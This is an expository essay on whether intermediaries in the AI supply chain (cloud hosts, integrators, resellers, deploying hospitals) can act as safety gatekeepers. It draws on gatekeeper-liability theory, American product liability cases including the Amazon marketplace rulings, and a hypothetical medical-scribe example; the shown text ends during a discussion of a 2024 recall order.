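# Can resellers and downstream deployers act as safety gatekeepers for AI systems?

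## Who stands between an AI developer and the person affected?

Most people who encounter an artificial intelligence (AI) system have no dealings with the company that trained it, the *developer*. They come across the system in another firm's product or service, such as a bank's help page, a phone app or the software on a doctor's desk. Any firm between the developer and the person affected is an *intermediary*, or downstream firm. Some intermediaries run the model on their computers, some build it into a product, some resell that product, and some use it on their own customers, patients or staff. Legal scholars call a party a *gatekeeper* when it can prevent someone else's harmful conduct by withholding its cooperation, as an auditor can by refusing to sign a company's accounts.

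Cost explains much of this arrangement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of building a leading general-purpose system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Most firms therefore rent or adapt a model that someone else trained. The generality of the models explains the rest. A model that can write, summarise and code is useful in thousands of trades, most of which its developer cannot foresee. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that developers of older, single-purpose systems knew the final use and often worked on it with the customer.

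### One product and five firms

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation trains a language model, and a second adapts it into the app using data from two unrelated hospitals. A cloud host, a reseller and a hospital that uses the app complete the chain. Such products, which the English health service calls ambient scribes, are already in use. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (third version, July 2026) sets out what a hospital should do before and after it adopts one.

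The developer trains the model on an enormous collection of text and other data. The model makes predictions, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model when the predictions are wrong. These numbers, called *weights*, set the strength of the connections between nodes in the network and largely determine what the model produces in response to an input. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Some developers publish their weights, which makes the model *open-weight*. The developer in this example keeps its weights, its training data and the results of its own safety tests private.

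The next party is a cloud host, a company that rents out computing power. It runs the model on its servers and sells use of it through an *application programming interface* (API), a set of rules for how one piece of software sends requests to another. Customers send text and get text back without ever holding the model. The host accumulates accounts and *usage logs*, which record how many requests each customer sent and when, and sometimes what the requests contained. Real arrangements can have several layers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reached OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.

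The *integrator* is the firm that builds the scribe by turning a model into a system. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system in which OpenAI combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. Our integrator adds speech recognition, note templates and filters that block unsuitable output. It also writes a *system prompt*, a set of instructions sent with every doctor's request, which might tell the model to use certain headings and never to propose a diagnosis. A system prompt can greatly change a system's behaviour, but it does not change the model's weights, which is why *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) counts it as part of the system rather than the model.

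The integrator may also *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on new data, here transcripts of consultations and the notes that doctors wrote afterwards. This changes either the model's weights or the numbers in a small add-on that engineers attach to the original model. The integrator holds the system prompt, the fine-tuning data and the error reports from its customers, but it does not normally hold the model itself unless the model is open-weight.

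A hospital can buy a scribe directly from its developer or through the supplier of the hospital's electronic patient records, and NHS England treats these as separate markets. Suppose the records supplier sells another firm's scribe as an add-on to its own software. The supplier is then a *reseller*, a firm that passes on a model, or a product containing one, largely unchanged. It handles the contract, product description, price list and help-desk calls. Retailers, app stores and cloud companies' online marketplaces do similar work on a larger scale.

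The hospital comes last. It is the *deployer*, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. Unlike anyone else's, its material includes recordings of consultations, draft notes, the doctors' corrections, and a phone call from a patient who says the letter to her surgeon names the wrong knee. That patient is the person affected, though she chose none of these firms and may know only one by name.

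The terms for these parties vary between sources, which causes confusion. European Union law calls the developer a "provider". *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for the firm that adapts the model, "user" for an organisation such as the hospital, and "recipient" for the patient.

### How large the chain is

Few real chains are this linear. A cloud company may train its own models, host its rivals' models and sell finished applications. Cen and colleagues therefore map the industry as a network, built from more than 13,000 public documents (news stories, press releases and company blogs) dated November 2022 to October 2026. They found about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after dropping those that rarely appear.

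The ties between these organisations are concentrated in a small group. Among companies, the best-connected tenth hold 80% of all ties and 84.6% of those that concern AI models. Concentration has tended to rise even as the number of firms has grown. These figures count publicly reported relationships, and Cen and colleagues suspect that revenue is even more concentrated. Their search started from 36 large model providers, so it covers the firms around those providers best and the most distant deployers worst. A clinic's purchase of an AI scribe, for example, can go unreported. The true number of deployers must therefore be far higher than 9,700. Still, a great many downstream firms probably depend on a small number of developers.

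### Four jobs under one name

People who want intermediaries to act as gatekeepers may mean any of four jobs, and a firm well placed to do one may be very bad at another.

*Vetting* means checking a system's safety before selling or using it, with the option of refusing it. Every intermediary could do this when it makes its own choice: the host chooses which models to list, the integrator which model to build on, the reseller which products to carry, and the hospital which to buy. The hospital has the strongest reason to check carefully, and in England it also has a procedure for doing so. It should obtain the supplier's *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe for a stated use, and then write its own for the wards and clinics where the scribe will run. England also has a national registry of scribe suppliers, but it relies on self-certification.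 NHS England checks only that a supplier's submission is complete and endorses none of the products, so the hospital has to judge their safety itself.

The integrator is mostly responsible for configuring the system safely, because it writes the system prompt, sets the filters and decides what the scribe may write into a patient's record. The hospital controls fewer settings, such as who may use the scribe and whether a doctor must approve each note before anyone acts on it. A reseller that only passes on login details configures nothing. These settings matter because language models are flexible. A doctor who types a free-text instruction may unintentionally get a suggested diagnosis from a product sold only for taking notes, and NHS England expects suppliers to build in safeguards against that.

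Monitoring a system in use requires both data on how it is running and checks of its output against what actually happened, and one organisation rarely has both. A host can see from its logs that traffic has doubled or that requests are failing. An integrator can compare error reports across all its customers and spot a fault that appeared everywhere in the same week. But neither can tell from a scribe's fluent, well-formatted note that the patient said something else. Only people at the hospital can compare the note with the consultation, and NHS England asks hospitals to collect and analyse their own monitoring data independently of the manufacturer's. It mentions accents, regional dialects and speech disorders as things to watch, since a scribe that works well in one town may do worse in another.

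Firms can also withdraw the product, though they differ mainly in how much use they can stop. A hospital can switch off the scribe for its own doctors. A reseller can stop offering it and perhaps suspend existing customers, and the integrator can pull it from every hospital at once. The host can cut off API access, which stops every product that reaches the model through its servers, including those doing no harm. If the developer had published the weights, nobody could recall the copies. The firms that can stop the most use are generally the furthest from the patient, while the hospital, which is likely to learn of an injury first, can stop only its own use.

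*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) proposes giving each of these jobs to whoever has the information and capability to do it, or has substantially more of them than others in the chain. That is sensible, but the document applies the same formula to developers and downstream firms, so it doesn't settle the hard cases. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that developers usually have the technical expertise and deployers know the setting. Many failures can be understood only with both kinds of knowledge. Reed and colleagues conclude that no single actor in the chain has a complete picture.

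### Fault and defect

Liability law affects these firms mostly after somebody gets hurt. A *negligence* claim depends on whether a firm took reasonable care. A patient who sues the hospital would have to show that it took less care than a sensible hospital would, for example by letting doctors file the scribe's notes unread, and that this lapse caused her injury.

Under *strict liability*, a firm pays for harm caused by a defect in its product, however careful it was. American courts developed the rule in the mid-twentieth century for mass-produced goods. An article in Lawfare quotes Justice Roger Traynor of California, who reasoned that manufacturing processes had become "either inaccessible to or beyond the ken of the general public". An injured customer could therefore hardly prove that the manufacturer had been careless.

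The rule extends well beyond the factory. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a 1998 summary of American law that judges often follow, applies it to anyone "engaged in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products", in the text that CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* reprints. On its face that includes a reseller. The *Restatement* recognises three kinds of defect, and the scribe can illustrate each of them:

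- A **manufacturing defect** exists when a product departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. A server that loads a corrupted copy of the weights would be an example.
- A **design defect** lies in the plan itself: the product is just what its makers intended, and a reasonable alternative design would have made it safer. Imagine a scribe that records a patient's "what if it's cancer?" as a diagnosis, when a simple flag on uncertain passages would have caught the mistake.
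- A **warning defect** is a failure to give adequate instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk. The supplier might know that accuracy drops for patients with a speech disorder and leave that out of the manual.

Besides a defect, the claimant must prove damage and show that the defect caused it. Products that work as they should can also hurt people. The Open Casebook text on torts gives the example of a car that ploughed into a bicycle shop with nothing apparently wrong with it.

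Even if a court treats software as a product, language models fit product liability law awkwardly. Intact copies of the same weights are identical, so an AI medical scribe that invents a symptom in one note out of several hundred probably has no manufacturing defect. The claimant would have to challenge its design or its warnings, which is harder than pointing to a broken part.

The hospital may also be liable. NHS England describes liability for AI products as "largely uncharted" and cautions that a claim may default to the hospital trust if nobody can establish another liable party, or if the supplier lacks sufficient cover. The trust cannot hand its duty of care to patients to a contractor, although it may still sue the supplier afterwards.

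### The question

Suppose the developer updates its model. Hopkins and colleagues note that updates can disrupt products built on a model, and after this update the scribe starts to omit drug allergies from one summary in three hundred. Busy doctors approve some of those summaries. To act, the hospital would need to recognise a pattern even though each doctor sees only one omission. The integrator would need to connect the pattern with the update, and the developer would need to learn that allergies matter to a product it may never have heard of.

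Suppliers of safety components for cars and railways pass on some of this knowledge by stating the conditions under which their safety claims hold and what the buyer must do to keep them true. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends that AI developers do the same, and reports that firms building on their models must currently work out their own safety arguments. Which firms in this chain could stop an unsafe system before it hurts someone, and what would they need to know?

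## When does making an intermediary responsible prevent harm?

Lawmakers who want one firm to guard against another's wrongdoing usually make the first firm liable when it fails to do so. Whether this prevents harm depends a great deal on whether that firm can check for problems. An accountant who fears a lawsuit can examine the client's books, but a shopkeeper who sells sealed batteries may have no useful way of checking what is inside them. The shopkeeper can still respond to the threat of a lawsuit by raising the price, buying insurance or no longer selling batteries.

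The usual starting point is Reinier Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, who asked when the law should impose liability on people who are not the main authors of misconduct but might be able to prevent it. Penalties for the wrongdoer normally exist already, so this *gatekeeper liability* comes on top of them and has costs of its own. Kraakman thought it likely to succeed under four conditions:

1. Practicable penalties fail to deter the wrongdoer.
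2. The gatekeeper's private incentives to guard the gate are too weak.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whoever else the wrongdoer could turn to.
4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

When penalties fail to deter misconduct and the gatekeeper doesn't care about preventing it, making the gatekeeper liable solves the problem only if the gatekeeper can detect the misconduct and stop it. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, warns that such conditions are hard to establish, because gatekeeper liability must always be compared with acting against the wrongdoer directly.

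### Auditors and pharmacists

In a University of Chicago doctoral dissertation, Huang explains why fines alone are a poor deterrent. A fine cannot take more than the offender owns, so beyond that point the state has to catch more offenders, which is expensive. Auditors are the standard example of an intermediary that can prevent harm because they come close to meeting all four conditions. An auditor sees a company's figures before the shares go on sale, has the training to spot misstatements, and can refuse to provide the signature the company needs to reach investors.

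Auditors also have some reason to be strict even when no law requires it. If an auditor misses a fraud, investors may demand a higher return from its other clients, and those clients will look for a different auditor. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) lists the reasons this discipline can fail: one client's fees may matter more to the auditor than its wider reputation, consulting work for the same client makes this worse, and outsiders often cannot tell afterwards that a gatekeeper failed. Liability is meant to give gatekeepers a reason to be strict when concern for their reputation is not enough.

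Pharmacists can limit access to a controlled drug by refusing to fill a prescription. Pharmacy Times describes a lawsuit over a roadside collision in which a driver under the influence of such a drug killed one man and severely injured another. She served nine months, and the threat of such a penalty had not deterred her. The families sued her, two doctors and the seven pharmacies that had supplied her, arguing that pharmacists kept filling her prescriptions after someone had told them about her drug abuse.

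The patient had seven pharmacies to choose from, so if one had refused her, she could have gone to another. The state had a programme that tracked the dispensing of controlled drugs. If pharmacists consult a shared record like this, they can easily detect when a patient is using several pharmacies, and the patient has fewer places to go. Sellers of AI face the same difficulty when they act alone. If one marketplace refuses a model, its developer can try another or sell directly.

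### The power to refuse and the ability to tell

*A Gatekeeper Approach to Product Liability for Amazon* (Martin, 2021) finds that Amazon meets all of Kraakman's conditions for gatekeeper liability. Many of the outside vendors on its site are anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. In one case, a defective chinstrap let a motorcyclist's helmet fly off in a fatal crash. A court ordered the manufacturer to pay $1.9 million, but four years after the death it had not paid. Amazon takes a commission on dangerous products as well as safe ones, so it gains little by turning vendors away. Its contracts let it suspend any vendor or listing at its discretion.

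Martin is convincing on penalties and incentives but less so on detection. The right to remove a helmet from sale does not help anyone discover that its strap is weak. The easy precaution Martin has in mind, excluding vendors who are untraceable or could not pay damages, checks the vendor rather than the helmet.

Copyright scholars distinguish *legal control* from *actual control*, terms Martin takes from the legal scholar Assaf Hamdani. A firm has legal control when a contract lets it restrict what another party does. It has actual control when it can also tell harmful conduct from harmless conduct in practice. Cloud hosts and app stores have plenty of legal control over the AI products they carry. I think the case for using them as gatekeepers depends mostly on how much actual control they have, which is a separate, factual question.

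Direct penalties also work better for some AI products than for others. A leading developer has a known address and a lot of money, so an injured person can often sue it, and a claim against a reseller adds less. An anonymous group that fine-tunes an open-weight model and uploads the result is much more like the Amazon vendors who could not be found.

An intermediary's incentive to prevent harm depends on who gets hurt. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, point out that a platform has no financial reason to avoid harming people outside its network. When a firm resells a medical scribe to a hospital, the hospital is its customer and the patient is an outsider. If the patient is injured because her letter names the wrong knee, the injury costs the reseller nothing unless the hospital complains or a court intervenes.

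Another difficulty is that Kraakman wrote about misconduct, which somebody usually knows about and hides. With an AI model, even the developer may not know about a flaw. A reseller can threaten to drop the product, but the developer can't disclose a flaw it doesn't know about, so somebody would have to find it first.

### The cheapest cost avoider

Kraakman's conditions apply to one candidate at a time, whereas Guido Calabresi, another American legal scholar, compared candidates and argued that the cost of an accident should fall on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that can prevent it with the least money and trouble. Suppose a developer could correct a fault once for $10,000, while each of 500 hospitals would have to spend $1,000 working around it. The hospitals would spend $500,000 in total, fifty times as much, so the developer is the cheapest cost avoider. If the fault appears only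 because one clinic put its microphone next to a noisy fan, the clinic is the cheapest cost avoider.

Catherine Sharkey uses this test in *Holding Amazon Liable as a Seller of Defective Goods* (2020) to argue that Amazon should be liable for defective products its vendors sell, because it is the party best placed to reduce the risk. But the test can also place responsibility further up the supply chain. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sharkey draws on a case in which a firm made turbines without asbestos and another firm's asbestos gaskets were added later. The US Supreme Court held that the turbine maker could be liable for failing to warn the workers, reasoning that the maker of the main product is often better placed to warn than the maker of the part. Sharkey suggests that, by analogy, the developer of an image generator may have to warn or add safeguards once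 it learns that others are fine-tuning it to make sexual images of children.

So the firm that should pay can differ from one risk to the next, and it is not automatically the last one to alter or sell the product. For AI agents that act on a person's behalf, *Delegation Rights* (2026) makes the agent's provider responsible for actions outside the agent's authority and for missing logs, the platform where the agent operates responsible for careless login security, and the account holder responsible for fraudulent instructions.

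The test is harder to apply when prevention takes two parties. For example, when the updated scribe omits drug allergies, neither the hospital nor the integrator could cheaply prevent the next omission alone. Nobody has good figures on what prevention costs for new AI products, so deciding who could do it most cheaply is also partly a guess.

### What checking is worth to a seller

Simple arithmetic shows when a liable seller has reason to check its products. The figures below are hypothetical. A seller considers products one at a time and earns a margin M on each one it sells. A fraction p of the products are dangerous, and each dangerous one it sells creates a liability of L. The seller can run a test, at a cost of c per product, that catches a share s of the dangerous products and wrongly rejects a share f of the safe ones.

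When the test stops a dangerous product, the seller avoids the liability but gives up the margin, so it gains L − M. When the test rejects a safe product, the seller loses M for nothing. Screening pays if

p·s·(L − M) > (1 − p)·f·M + c

Suppose 2% of products are dangerous, the liability is $1 million, the margin is $50,000, and the test costs $5,000 and has a false-alarm rate of 5%. False alarms then cost an average of $2,450 per product, and adding the cost of the test brings the right-hand side to $7,450. The left-hand side depends on how well the test detects dangerous products and how often victims collect damages.

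| Situation | Gain from stopping dangerous products | Cost of test and false alarms | Net result per product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test catches 60% | $11,400 | $7,450 | gains $3,950 |
| Test catches 20% | $3,800 | $7,450 | loses $3,650 |
| Test catches 60%, but only half of victims win damages | $5,400 | $7,450 | loses $2,050 |

With full liability, testing breaks even if it catches about 39% of dangerous products. If it catches fewer, a seller who cares only about money skips it. The seller is still liable, and expects to pay out $20,000 for each product it sells (2% of $1 million). It will add some of that to the price or pay an insurer to carry the risk. Liability then works as insurance. Victims benefit from the compensation, but the seller has vetted nothing, and the same proportion of its products is dangerous as before.

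If a court raised the damages above roughly $1.9 million in this example, even the 20% test would be worth running. But the seller would turn away about twelve safe products for every dangerous one it caught, and four out of five dangerous products would still get through.

A seller may also abandon the whole category. Suppose 6% of products are dangerous and the seller cannot raise its prices. With the 20% test, it loses money whether it screens or not, so it stops selling the category. With the 60% test, it screens and still earns $16,850 on average for each product it considers. Leaving the market prevents harm but also removes the safe products. Huang describes how some banks similarly pulled out of Caribbean countries altogether when they faced penalties for serving money launderers. Such withdrawals cut off customers with risky profiles who already had trouble getting a bank account,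 and neither the banks' decisions nor the penalties reflect that harm.

A bank can also tighten its checks mainly to send suspicious customers to a rival. The rival then tightens its own, and in Huang's account both banks end up spending more on checks than is useful to society. The arithmetic for a single seller leaves out this shift to rivals because it counts every dangerous product the seller turns away as one that hurts nobody.

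### Strict liability or fault

The calculation assumed strict liability rather than a fault rule such as negligence. Martin, following Hamdani, prefers strict liability partly because it lets the seller decide how much checking is worthwhile. Under a fault rule, a judge has to decide and may demand too much or too little. This is a serious problem for AI, because the judge would have to decide how much a reseller should have tested somebody else's model.

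However, *Gatekeeper Liability* (Hamdani, 2003) argues that wider liability can also hurt honest clients, because it makes gatekeepers charge more. If a gatekeeper can't tell wrongdoers from law-abiding clients, it charges them all a price that reflects the average risk, and that higher price may drive out only the law-abiding.

This effect can reinforce itself. In an illustrative market, 100 suppliers offer one product each, 98 of them safe and two dangerous, and the seller passes its expected liability back to all the suppliers as a fee of $20,000 each. Half of the safe suppliers can no longer make a profit and leave. Both dangerous ones stay, because cutting corners saves them more than the fee. Now two products in 51 are dangerous, and the fee has to rise to about $39,000, which pushes out more of the safe suppliers. Hamdani does not predict this result in every market. According to Langenbucher,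 he also allows that liability may leave the mix of clients unchanged.

Hamdani concludes, in a passage Martin quotes, that a third party should be liable only if it can both distinguish law-breaking clients from law-abiding ones and prevent the wrongdoing at reasonably low cost. This is close to requiring actual control. Hamdani prefers a fault rule where regulators know exactly how much care a gatekeeper should take. Under that rule, a gatekeeper that has taken proper care owes nothing for the wrongdoing it fails to stop, so it has no such liability costs to pass on to honest clients. No regulator yet knows exactly how much care is right for AI.

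Eric Goldman raises a similar worry about online marketplaces in *The Case Against Holding Amazon Liable for Third-Party Merchants’ Sales*. He expects liability to keep many legitimate merchants out, and asks why a marketplace would try to ensure safety if it will inevitably fail and be held liable.

One good reply from supporters of strict liability is that Amazon can still compensate victims when the vendor has vanished. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that in lawsuits over AI, a claimant who has to prove fault needs evidence of how the person and the system interacted, and that strict liability serves victims better where that evidence is genuinely unavailable. But missing logs should not be treated as neutral if the developer or deployer controlled the logging. I find the compensation argument persuasive, but it is an argument for insurance, and a compulsory insurance fund could also pay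 victims.

Making an intermediary liable can prevent harm by putting pressure on its suppliers. Martin expects that if Amazon were liable for injuries caused by vendors' products, it would admit only solvent vendors who agree to *indemnify* it, meaning they promise by contract to cover its losses. The firm that made the product would then bear the cost of an injury, which would give it a reason to make a safer one. Amazon wouldn't need to know in advance which products are unsafe, because the indemnity applies after an injury. A flat fee on vendors wouldn't create this incentive, because careful and careless vendors would pay the same.

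In the early twentieth century, American courts held dance hall owners liable for copyright infringement when the bands they hired played protected songs without permission, even if the owners had no say in the choice of music. Owners who couldn't tell which songs were protected could still refuse to hire a band that had no licence.

This mechanism works only if the gatekeeper has bargaining power and the supplier has money. Both conditions hold when Amazon deals with a solvent vendor, one of more than two million on its site. A small firm that resells a leading developer's model has little bargaining power, because it needs the developer far more than the developer needs it. If it can't get an indemnity, it will have to pay any damages itself.

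In *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (2001), Frank Partnoy argued for strict liability in finance. Under his proposal, banks, lawyers and accountants who worked on a fraudulent share issue would have to pay part of the damages, even if they had been diligent. They could limit their share to a percentage disclosed beforehand. According to Huang, Partnoy thought that gatekeepers were spending too much on satisfying the legal test of diligence. The same could happen with AI if a fault rule rewarded resellers for extensive paperwork that caught few dangerous products.

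Spier and Van Loo are more optimistic about detection. They argue that platforms can now prevent many harms through automated monitoring, so economics does not support a broad shield from liability. In the calculation, they expect s to rise and c to fall. The simple version holds s fixed, but liability would also give a platform a reason to look for a better test. Better detection is plausible for a listing that falsely advertises a safety certificate, but less obviously so for a language model that fails one time in three hundred. Spier and Van Loo also recall that American judges carved out exceptions to strict liability after economists criticised applying it to sellers who could not have prevented the harm.

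### Firms hired to check AI

Another kind of gatekeeper sells compliance checks, which help companies show that they follow AI laws. Langenbucher sorts these gatekeepers into three groups. Established auditors and law firms know the regulations and have reputations to protect. New specialist firms know AI better but have little reputation to lose. The third group consists of public bodies, or private firms with public accreditation, that have a formal role under an AI law, such as the *notified bodies* that assess certain products under the European Union's AI Act.

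A client pays an inspection firm to validate the client's compliance, whereas a reseller earns money when the product sells. Both have a motive to approve too much, but an inspector is at least hired to inspect and can ask for access to the system as part of the contract.

Langenbucher rejects extending strict liability from finance to firms that certify AI systems. Accountants work with settled principles, while AI researchers still disagree about what "fairness" and "explainability" mean. The laws are new and often vague, and leave much of the detail to standard-setting bodies. A new firm with no reputation at stake may profit from issuing favourable certificates. The public is also likely to think a certificate covers far more than the narrow question the firm was hired to answer. Under strict liability, firms would then face claims they could not reasonably defend, and would respond with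 excessive and inefficient checks. She notes that neither the United States nor Germany imposed strict liability on auditors towards investors, even after the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard.

She proposes transparency and governance rules instead. Gatekeepers would publish their testing methods and standards in aggregate, and issue a short certificate or score for each case. This would protect trade secrets while letting others see how standards develop. Gatekeepers would also be subject to accreditation and independence rules. Client companies would set up something like an audit committee, where engineers, lawyers and board members could understand one another's work.

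Eckstein and Shapira argue in *Compliance Gatekeepers* that prosecutors should stop treating companies leniently for hiring outside compliance experts unless those experts face a meaningful threat of liability, or are at least subject to transparency. The two positions overlap on transparency but differ on whether the threat of a lawsuit would improve the experts' checks or only make them longer.

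Only some of Langenbucher's reasons apply to resellers. A reseller that has to vet a model for fairness would face the same unsettled definitions. But strict liability is easier to apply to a seller than to an inspector, because a claim for physical injury starts from a more definite event than a claim that a certificate was wrong. A reseller with no useful test of its own could require a certificate from an accredited body, and would then screen about as well as that body's test does.

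Several gatekeepers in one chain can still leave gaps. Tuch examines a proposal under which financial gatekeepers would report suspicions to a regulator in return for immunity. Narrow immunity would make reporting another burden, while broad immunity would give a gatekeeper less reason to keep looking once it has reported. He still supports the proposal, and would extend it so that gatekeepers on the same transaction share information, since none of them may know enough alone to be suspicious. The hospital and the integrator with the faulty scribe may likewise each know too little to suspect a problem.

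## Why are sellers liable for defects they did not cause, and does that make them check?

In October 1958 Chester Vandermark bought a new Ford from Maywood Bell, a California dealer. About six weeks later the brakes came on by themselves on a freeway, and the car hit a light post, seriously injuring him and his sister. An expert witness blamed a brake piston that had not moved back far enough. Dirt, a wrong-sized part or poor assembly could have caused that.

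In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co* (Traynor, 1964), the California Supreme Court held a car dealer strictly liable, even though it upheld the jury's verdict that the dealer had not been negligent. Traynor called retailers "an integral part of the overall producing and marketing enterprise", which should bear the cost of injuries from its defective products. He gave three reasons for holding retailers liable. The retailer may be the only member of that enterprise whom the victim can reach. It may help to make the product safe, or be able to press the manufacturer to do so. And retailers and manufacturers deal with each other continually, so they can settle between themselves who finally pays.

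Only the reason about pressure and safety assumes that the retailer can influence the product. The other two would apply even if the retailer never inspected what it sold. Traynor also hedged the safety reason, writing that a retailer "may" have this influence in some cases.

Maywood Bell also worked on the cars it sold, though. Ford relied on its dealers for the final inspections, corrections and adjustments that made its cars ready to drive. Maywood Bell had removed the power steering unit before the sale, and it serviced the car afterwards. Vandermark testified that the car had already veered across two lanes once and that he had told the dealer's service attendant about it, but the dealer's records showed no complaint. So this retailer had the tools to find a brake fault and perhaps a warning that one existed, which is more than most retailers have. But the court's rule covered any retailer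 in the business of distributing goods to the public, whether or not it had such tools or a warning.

The dealer also could not avoid liability by contract. Its warranty promised only to replace defective parts, for 90 days or 4,000 miles, and the court called that restriction immaterial. Where strict liability applies in this form, a reseller cannot disclaim it in its terms of service.

Manufacturers themselves had been strictly liable for only a year. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.* (Traynor, 1963), the same judge had ruled for a man whose home workshop tool threw a piece of wood at his forehead. The rule covered a manufacturer that sells an article "knowing that it is to be used without inspection for defects". American strict liability therefore started by assuming that nobody would check a product after it left the factory.

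### The two Restatements

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, set out the rule for the whole country in section 402A of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts* in 1965. A seller is liable for physical harm from a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user if the seller is in the business of selling such products and the product reaches the user without substantial change. The rule covers retailers and wholesalers, but not a neighbour who once sells a jar of jam.

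The official commentary defined an unreasonably dangerous product as one more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Some courts considered even this test too demanding. *Cronin v. J.B.E. Olson* (1972) involved a van with a metal fastening that snapped because it was full of holes and cracks. The California Supreme Court dropped the "unreasonably dangerous" requirement because it made the injured person prove something too much like negligence.

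The *Restatement (Third)* of 1998 took the opposite approach to design defects. The claimant generally has to show that there was a reasonable alternative design, not just that the danger was unexpected. The failure to adopt that design may be the seller's own or that of any earlier firm in the chain, so a retailer can be liable for a design decision it had no power to make.

This test is hard to meet for an AI product. A patient who sues the reseller of a medical scribe would have to show what the integrator or the developer could have built instead, and those firms hold most of the evidence. The reseller may not have it either. If few claims succeed, the reseller can expect to pay little, so it has little financial reason to run tests.

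### How an innocent seller leaves the case

Many state legislatures have since cut the retailer's liability back. Sweeny (2018), in *Sellers Beware*, counted 26 states besides Illinois with some exception for sellers who did not make the product. Lawyers often call these innocent-seller laws. The Illinois version, section 2-621 of the state's Code of Civil Procedure, works as follows in the text that the Illinois General Assembly's *Product liability actions* prints as valid:

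1. The injured person sues the seller on a strict liability claim. This stops the clock on the time limit for that claim against the seller.
2. The seller files a sworn statement that correctly identifies the manufacturer.
3. The injured person sues the manufacturer.
4. Once the manufacturer has answered the complaint, or should have, the court must dismiss the strict liability claim against the seller.
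5. The injured person can later ask the court to bring the seller back. The grounds are that the time limit bars a claim against the manufacturer, that the seller named the wrong firm, that the manufacturer no longer exists or is beyond the court's reach, or that it cannot pay a judgment or a reasonable settlement.

Step 5 mattered in Martin Cassidy's lawsuit against China Vitamins over injuries from a product made in China. The company named the Chinese manufacturer and left the case. Cassidy then won a default judgment of more than $9 million against the manufacturer but could not collect it. In 2018 a divided Illinois Supreme Court ruled in his favour, holding that a seller can be brought back into a case without proof that the manufacturer is bankrupt or defunct.

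The exit also depends on the seller knowing who made the product. FindLaw reports an Alabama case in which a lawyer spent about 30 hours online trying to identify the maker of a hunter's tree stand. The retailer, Cabela's, answered the lawsuit by saying it could not identify the maker without inspecting the stand.

A law of this kind gives sellers good reasons to keep records of their suppliers and to avoid suppliers who might vanish. It gives them much less reason to examine the goods, because a seller whose manufacturer is solvent and easy to find will normally be dismissed from the case whether or not it tested the product.

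The Illinois exceptions may even discourage testing. A seller cannot get the claim dismissed if it actually knew of the defect, created it, had significant control over the product's design or manufacture, or gave the manufacturer instructions or warnings about the alleged defect. Suppose two shops sell the same heater. One tests it, finds that the casing gets rather hot, writes to the manufacturer and keeps selling it. The other doesn't test it. After a fire that starts in the casing, the first shop may have to stay in the lawsuit while the second gets the claim against it dismissed.

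This effect has limits. A shop that finds a serious defect and stops selling the heater prevents both the injury and the lawsuit. The valid Illinois text removes only the strict liability claim, so a careless shop can still be sued for negligence. The problem arises mostly when findings are ambiguous, which is common with AI. Tests of a language model nearly always find some failures, and a reseller that writes them down, reports them and keeps selling has created a record of what it knew.

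### Amazon in court

Online marketplaces tested the theory because they do much of what a shop does without owning the goods. According to Consumer Reports, Amazon has faced dozens of product liability lawsuits over other vendors' goods, with mixed outcomes. Five of these cases show how much courts disagreed.

| Case | Product and injury | Who shipped it | Can Amazon be strictly liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
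| *Oberdorf* (federal appeals court applying Pennsylvania law, 2019) | A dog collar broke, and the leash recoiled and blinded the buyer in one eye | Vendor | Yes, but the ruling did not survive |
| *Bolger* (California appeals court, 2020) | A laptop battery exploded and burned the buyer | Amazon | Yes |
| *Stiner* (Ohio Supreme Court, 2020) | An 18-year-old died after taking caffeine powder | Vendor | No |
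| *Loomis* (California appeals court, 2021) | A hoverboard caught fire and burned the buyer | Vendor | Yes |
| *McMillan* (Texas Supreme Court, 2021) | A toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control | Amazon | No |

The results don't track who handled the goods. Amazon lost in *Loomis* over a hoverboard it never touched, but won in *McMillan* over a remote control that had come from its own warehouse.

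The courts differed mainly in whether they started from the purposes of strict liability or the wording of state statutes. Those that ruled against Amazon started from the purposes. The *Oberdorf* judges considered factors close to Traynor's: the vendor had disappeared, Amazon could remove unsafe products from its site, and it could spread the cost through the fees it charges vendors. The two California courts built on *Vandermark* itself. The Texas and Ohio courts started from their states' statutes. Texas defined a seller as someone who gives up ownership of a product, and Amazon had never owned the remote control. Ohio required a supplier to have some control over the product, and the caffeine powder had gone straight from the vendor to the customer.

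The full appeals court set aside the *Oberdorf* ruling and asked the Pennsylvania Supreme Court to say what state law was. The parties settled in 2020, before that court answered.

The rulings against Amazon relied on its power over vendors and its ability to pay. None of them depended on what Amazon knew or on whether it had inspected anything.

### A recall order instead of a lawsuit

In July 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) decided unanimously that Amazon was the "distributor" of more than 400,000 hazardous items that other vendors had sold through its Fulfilled by Amazon service, in which Amazon stores and delivers the goods. The items included carbon monoxide detectors that did not work properly, hairdryers without protection against electrocution, and children's sleepwear that broke flammability standards.

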